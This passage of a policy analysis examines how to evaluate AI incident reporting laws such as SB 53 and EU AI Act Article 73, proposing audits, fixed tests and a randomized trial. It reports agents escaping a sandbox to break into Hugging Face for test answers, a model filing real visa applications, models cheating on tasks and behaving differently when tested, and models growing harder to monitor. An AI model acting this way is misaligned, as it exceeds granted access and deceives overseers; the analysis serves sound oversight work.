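Few of these arrangements cover every step from a report to a fix. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules do not reliably lead to independent investigations or to safety improvements across the industry. An office that receives a date and a short description can do little to find a cause, so there is little reason to expect accidents to fall. However, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes SB 53 as a way to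 generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. It could do so without preventing any accidents, so an evaluator should ask the state whether it wants to know if the law has produced useful evidence or if it has reduced accidents.

### One event, several counts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law, SB 53, did not cover the breach. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the law's four incident categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

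OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the AI Act, although similar incidents in future may not be. The same event could therefore raise Europe's incident count but not California's.

The definitions that Sidhu and colleagues compare differ most in how they treat near misses:

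| Source | What counts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Only some cases of deception |
| OECD | Injury, disruption of infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | No |
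| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | Yes |
| AIAAIC Repository | A public event that causes or potentially causes harm | Yes |

Even where a definition is broad, the count may leave out many events. The Commission's draft guidance includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the example of an incorrect medical analysis that leads a clinician to a harmful decision. Someone has to trace the harm back to the AI system before anyone can report it, so the number of reports will depend on how thoroughly hospitals investigate. For AI in medical devices, the text of the law in activeMind.legal's *Article 73* limits notification to breaches of fundamental rights, so an injury caused by such a device might never enter the Article 73 count.

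There is also no agreed way to decide what one incident is. In a case that Hoefer describes, Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill out a practice version of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, which could be counted as one fault, two episodes or 20 incidents. Suppose that in one year a developer has this fault and three others that each cause a single event, and that in the next year it has four faults that each cause a single event. The number of events would fall by 83 percent, from 23 to 4, but the number of faults would not change. It is best to record both numbers. It is also best to record the date of each event, because a count by date of disclosure would put all 20 applications in October, when Anthropic disclosed them.

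The draft European guidance may make evaluation harder. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises it for assuming that an incident is a single failure of one system, when several systems can interact and cause a series of failures.

California's definition of an incident may soon change. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends expanding incident reporting, and Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. A broader definition would raise the count even if AI became no more dangerous. The count could later fall without any improvement in safety, because the text of SB 53 on CounselStack lets the state recognise an equivalent federal reporting rule, including one that does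 not require developers to report to California. If developers switched to the federal rule, California's records might show almost no incidents.

AI models can help make old and new records comparable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) found that, after researchers refined its instructions, one model matched or exceeded the agreement between human classifiers on a pilot sample. An evaluator could have the same version of a model classify every report under both the old and new definitions, and have people check a sample.

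### Eight times as many users

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025 (Tech.eu, 2025, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*). If recorded incidents had tripled over that period, the number per user would have fallen by more than 60 percent.

But the number of users is a poor measure of exposure for agents. Someone who asks for a recipe and someone who leaves an agent running overnight each count as one user, and the Hugging Face breach happened in an internal test that involved no users. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments. An evaluator needs to know how many agent sessions ran, inside and outside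 the developer, and what the agent could do in each.

Models also improve quickly. *Trust but Verify* describes striking advances, from mathematics to coding, in the year after SB 53 passed. As models become able to handle longer tasks, agents will probably do more work in each session. Suppose agents misbehave once per 1,000 hours of work, measured by how long the work would take a skilled person, and the typical session grows from one hour of work to ten within a year. Misbehaviour per session would then rise about tenfold. If a reporting program halved the hourly rate during that year, the rate per session would still rise about fivefold, and the program would appear to have failed.

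Because developers replace their models so often, the years before and after a program starts will mostly involve different models. A new model may make fewer careless mistakes but do more damage when it goes wrong. Comparing sessions with the same model version before and after a fix avoids this problem. It can show whether the fix worked but not whether the whole program did.

### Too many reforms at once

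An evaluator studying whether OpenAI's new internal reporting process reduced incidents like the Hugging Face breach would need to account for other safety changes made at the same time. A developer that has just had such a breach will probably also change how it tests and contains its models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response to recent incidents.

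Suppose a developer cut off its test environments from the internet in the same month that it started a reporting process. The cutoff could prevent most breaches of this kind even if nobody filed a report, and the incident record could not show how much each change contributed. Records of why the developer made each fix might help. If they showed that an employee's report had led the developer to cut off access, the reporting process would deserve some of the credit.

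California's plans raise the same difficulty. The governor's recommendations combine wider incident reporting with mandatory safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and possible limits on AI that designs its own successors. Introducing the reporting rules a year before the other measures would make their effect easier to measure separately, but delaying safeguards for that reason alone would be hard to justify.

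A system that starts in 2027 would also start after a bad year. Some of the 2026 incidents may have been bad luck, and some were counted because people looked harder. According to Matias and Zhang, after the Hugging Face breach other developers found similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The count could fall in 2027 simply because companies have finished searching their old records.

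### Drawing lots among six developers

Random assignment would deal with most of these problems if there were enough developers. If a lottery gives a reporting program to three of six developers, there are 20 groups it could pick. If the program does nothing, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the lottery picks the three that would have improved most anyway. The one-sided p-value therefore cannot be lower than 0.05, however large the improvement. With five developers, it cannot be lower than 0.10.

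The trial can reach a p-value of even 0.05 only if each of the three developers with the program improves more than any of the three without it. Suppose the program cuts incidents by 30 percent, and developers' incident rates also change for other reasons, with a standard deviation of about 30 percent. The trial then has only about a one in three chance of getting this result. The real variation is probably larger, because one new model can change a developer's rate by much more than 30 percent.

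If the six developers start one at a time in random order, there are 720 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/720, or about 0.001. Such a low minimum is an advantage, but it doesn't mean the trial is likely to reach it. With three months between starts, the sixth developer would start 15 months after the first. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 13-fold in that time. Comparing developers in the same month removes changes that affect them all equally, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of new models, because developers release them at different times.

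A regulator probably could not exempt three developers from a reporting law, but it could randomise an additional measure, such as which developers first get an independent team to investigate their incidents. GovAI notes that the EU does not require such investigations. The trial would estimate what investigations add to mandatory reporting, which would help a regulator decide whether to pay for them.

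### Many companies, but the same models

Thousands of businesses, hospitals and public bodies use AI agents, so a trial among them could have plenty of participants. But many of them use the same models. If a report from one deployer leads a developer to correct a model, every deployer that uses the model benefits, including those in the control group.

Suppose agents misbehave once per 1,000 sessions at every company, and half of the companies join a reporting program. Their reports lead the developer to correct the model, which cuts misbehaviour by 20 percent at all the companies. The companies in the program also make local changes, such as requiring a person to approve payments, which cut misbehaviour there by another 10 percent.

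| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the program | 1.00 | 0.72 | −28% |
| Other companies | 1.00 | 0.80 | −20% |

The program prevented 28 percent of misbehaviour at companies in the program and 20 percent at the others. Comparing the two groups gives a reduction of only 10 percent (0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 0.90), because the comparison measures only the effect of changes confined to the companies in the program.

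Developers can measure the missing part, the effect of corrections to the model, with an experiment that railroads cannot run. Before releasing a correction to everyone, a developer can apply it to a random half of sessions for two weeks. Both halves involve the same companies, the same month and otherwise the same model, so a difference between them beyond chance comes from the correction. The evaluator can then combine this effect with that of local changes. If corrections to the model prevent 20 percent of misbehaviour and local changes prevent 10 percent of the rest, the total reduction is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 percent. A correction counts towards the program's effect only if the developer would not have made it without the program. It would be wrong to withhold a correction for a serious danger just to measure its effect.

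### Laws that start on different dates

Comparing New York with places that have no reporting law would reveal very little about the law's effect on the safety of frontier models. OpenAI sells the same models in New York and in Texas. If a report to New York leads to a correction, Texans get it too, so a comparison of the two states would show no effect even if the law prevented thousands of incidents.

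Article 73 may offer a better comparison, because many high-risk systems are local products. The main rules will apply from December 2027 to systems used for purposes such as hiring, and eight months later to AI built into regulated products. An evaluator could compare the two groups during those eight months. But that is a short period, since corrective actions at C3RS Site 1 took six months to begin. Hiring software also has little in common with AI inside a lift or a toy.

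Providers can also influence which rules apply to them. According to Cuatrecasas, a provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that design without additional obligations, unless it significantly changes the design. Some companies may therefore hurry to release products before the deadline. Comparing those products with later ones would mix the effect of the rules with the effects of older designs and rushed releases.

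EU countries are also preparing for the AI Act at different speeds. The Future of Privacy Forum found in July 2026 that only a limited number had notified the Commission of their contact points. If some start handling reports a year late, they could serve as a comparison group for locally made systems. However, a government that is slow to appoint a regulator may also be slow to do other things that affect safety.

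### Auditing a random sample of sessions

Auditors could get an independent measure by drawing random samples of agent sessions from before and after the program starts and checking the logs for misbehaviour, much as reviewers check hospital records. If agents misbehave in 1 session out of 1,000, detecting a 30 percent fall takes about 150,000 sessions from each period, which would include about 150 cases from before the program. The audit needs more sessions if one fault tends to cause several cases.

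Auditors can reduce the number of sessions they need to review by focusing on dangerous ones. Suppose the agent can use the internet or spend money in one-tenth of sessions, and those sessions account for 80 percent of misbehaviour. Their misbehaviour rate is then 8 per 1,000, eight times the overall rate, and 18,750 of them would contain about 150 cases.

An AI grader can also read all the logs and pass suspicious ones to people. If it flags 1 percent of 150,000 sessions, people have to read only 1,500. They also need to check how much the grader misses. If they read 3,000 unflagged sessions and find nothing, the 95 percent upper limit is still 1 missed case per 1,000 sessions, which is as high as the whole rate they are trying to measure. They would have to read about 30,000 with no misses to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000. People still matter for detection, too, and Sidhu and colleagues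 cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

The grader also has to remain equally good at finding misbehaviour. According to Uuk, the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If this is true, a fixed grader will miss more misbehaviour over time. Auditors can check for this by secretly adding examples of known misbehaviour to the logs. If the grader detects 180 of 200 examples before the program and 120 of 200 afterwards, its detection rate has fallen from 90 to 60 percent, and misbehaviour would seem to fall by a third even if the true rate had not changed.

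Session logs contain private information, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people from anonymised data. Auditors could therefore work inside the company's own systems and take away only the counts.

### Fixed tests

Another way to get an independent measure is to give each new model the same tasks and record how often it cheats. Arnold and Llerena mention that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. One model, asked to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead.

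Growing use and changing willingness to report don't affect the results of a fixed test. The test also needs relatively few runs, because misbehaviour is common in scenarios designed to provoke it. If a model cheated in 4 percent of runs, 3,750 runs would contain about 150 cases. But running 25 scenarios thousands of times would show how the model behaves in only those 25 situations, and real users will encounter many others.

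Evaluators should not treat a company's test results as a measure of its reporting program, because models from the same company can differ. Suppose a company's cheaper model cheats in 60 percent of test runs and its best model in 8 percent. If customers who had used only the cheaper model moved half of their work to the best one, they would encounter 43 percent less cheating in the tested scenarios, without any new safeguard.

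Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they would in real work, or worse if they treat the consequences as unreal. Either way, a difference between two models' results could come from how well each recognises tests. Running the same kinds of task in audited real sessions would help show whether the test results carry over.

Developers may also train their models to do well on a public test. To check for this, the testers can keep some scenarios secret. If cheating falls from 10 to 2 percent in the public scenarios but only from 10 to 8 percent in similar secret ones, most of the apparent improvement is specific to the public test. The testers would have to replace each secret scenario once developers have seen it, and run old and new scenarios together for a while to keep the results comparable.

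### A protocol

Deployers are probably the best units for a first trial, since there are many of them and they can start at the same time. The trial described here would test a confidential program among 240 companies that have already agreed to join. Employees would tell a third party what went wrong with an AI agent. The third party would look for causes, suggest changes the company could make locally, and report faults in the model to its developer.

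1. The evaluator collects data for a full year before the launch. Companies keep a random sample of their session logs from that year, because nobody can audit logs that a company has deleted.
2. Before looking at any results, the evaluator fixes the definition of serious misbehaviour, for example an action that the user did not authorise and that affects money, private data or someone else's computer. Auditors count faults, sessions and people harmed separately, and record near misses in their own category. If the definition has to change, they classify the same sessions both ways.
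3. Every company supplies the number of agent sessions each week, how much work the agents did, which model versions they used and what they had permission to do. The evaluator also records other safety measures, such as new containment rules, with their dates.
4. A lottery chooses 120 companies to start the program. The others wait for two years. The evaluator draws lots separately among users of each main model, so that a new release affects both groups about equally.
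5. Auditors examine a random sample of sessions from both groups without knowing which group or year a session comes from. They plant known cases each year to check the AI grader. The main result is the rate of serious misbehaviour in the second year of the program, because fixes take time.
6. The third party logs every fix, with the report that led to it, whether the company or developer already knew about the problem, and when the fix was complete. Where it is safe, developers try corrections to a model on a random half of sessions first.
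7. The evaluator publishes the analysis plan before the lottery. It specifies the main outcome, the statistical model, how to handle companies that leave, and which other comparisons the evaluator will make. Companies stay in the group that the lottery gave them even if they barely use the program.

Suppose auditors examine 2,500 sessions per company in the second year, or 600,000 in total, and find serious misbehaviour in 1 in 1,000 sessions at companies without the program. If companies' true rates vary with a standard deviation of half the average, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of about 26 percent caused by local changes. Using the first year's data could make the trial somewhat more sensitive.

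The plan also has to say what would count as failure. One reasonable rule is that the program has failed if both of these are true:

- The 95 percent confidence interval for local changes rules out a fall of 25 percent or more. With these numbers, that means an estimated fall of less than about 8 percent.
- Corrections to models that came from the program's reports prevented less than 5 percent of serious misbehaviour across both groups.

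A program with no effect would have about a 79 percent chance of meeting the first condition, compared with about 40 percent for a program whose local changes prevented 10 percent of misbehaviour. The regulator should therefore use this rule only if a benefit that small would not justify the cost. A program that failed would still count as a failure even if it had produced many reports or completed fixes, and the 120 companies waiting to start it would not do so.
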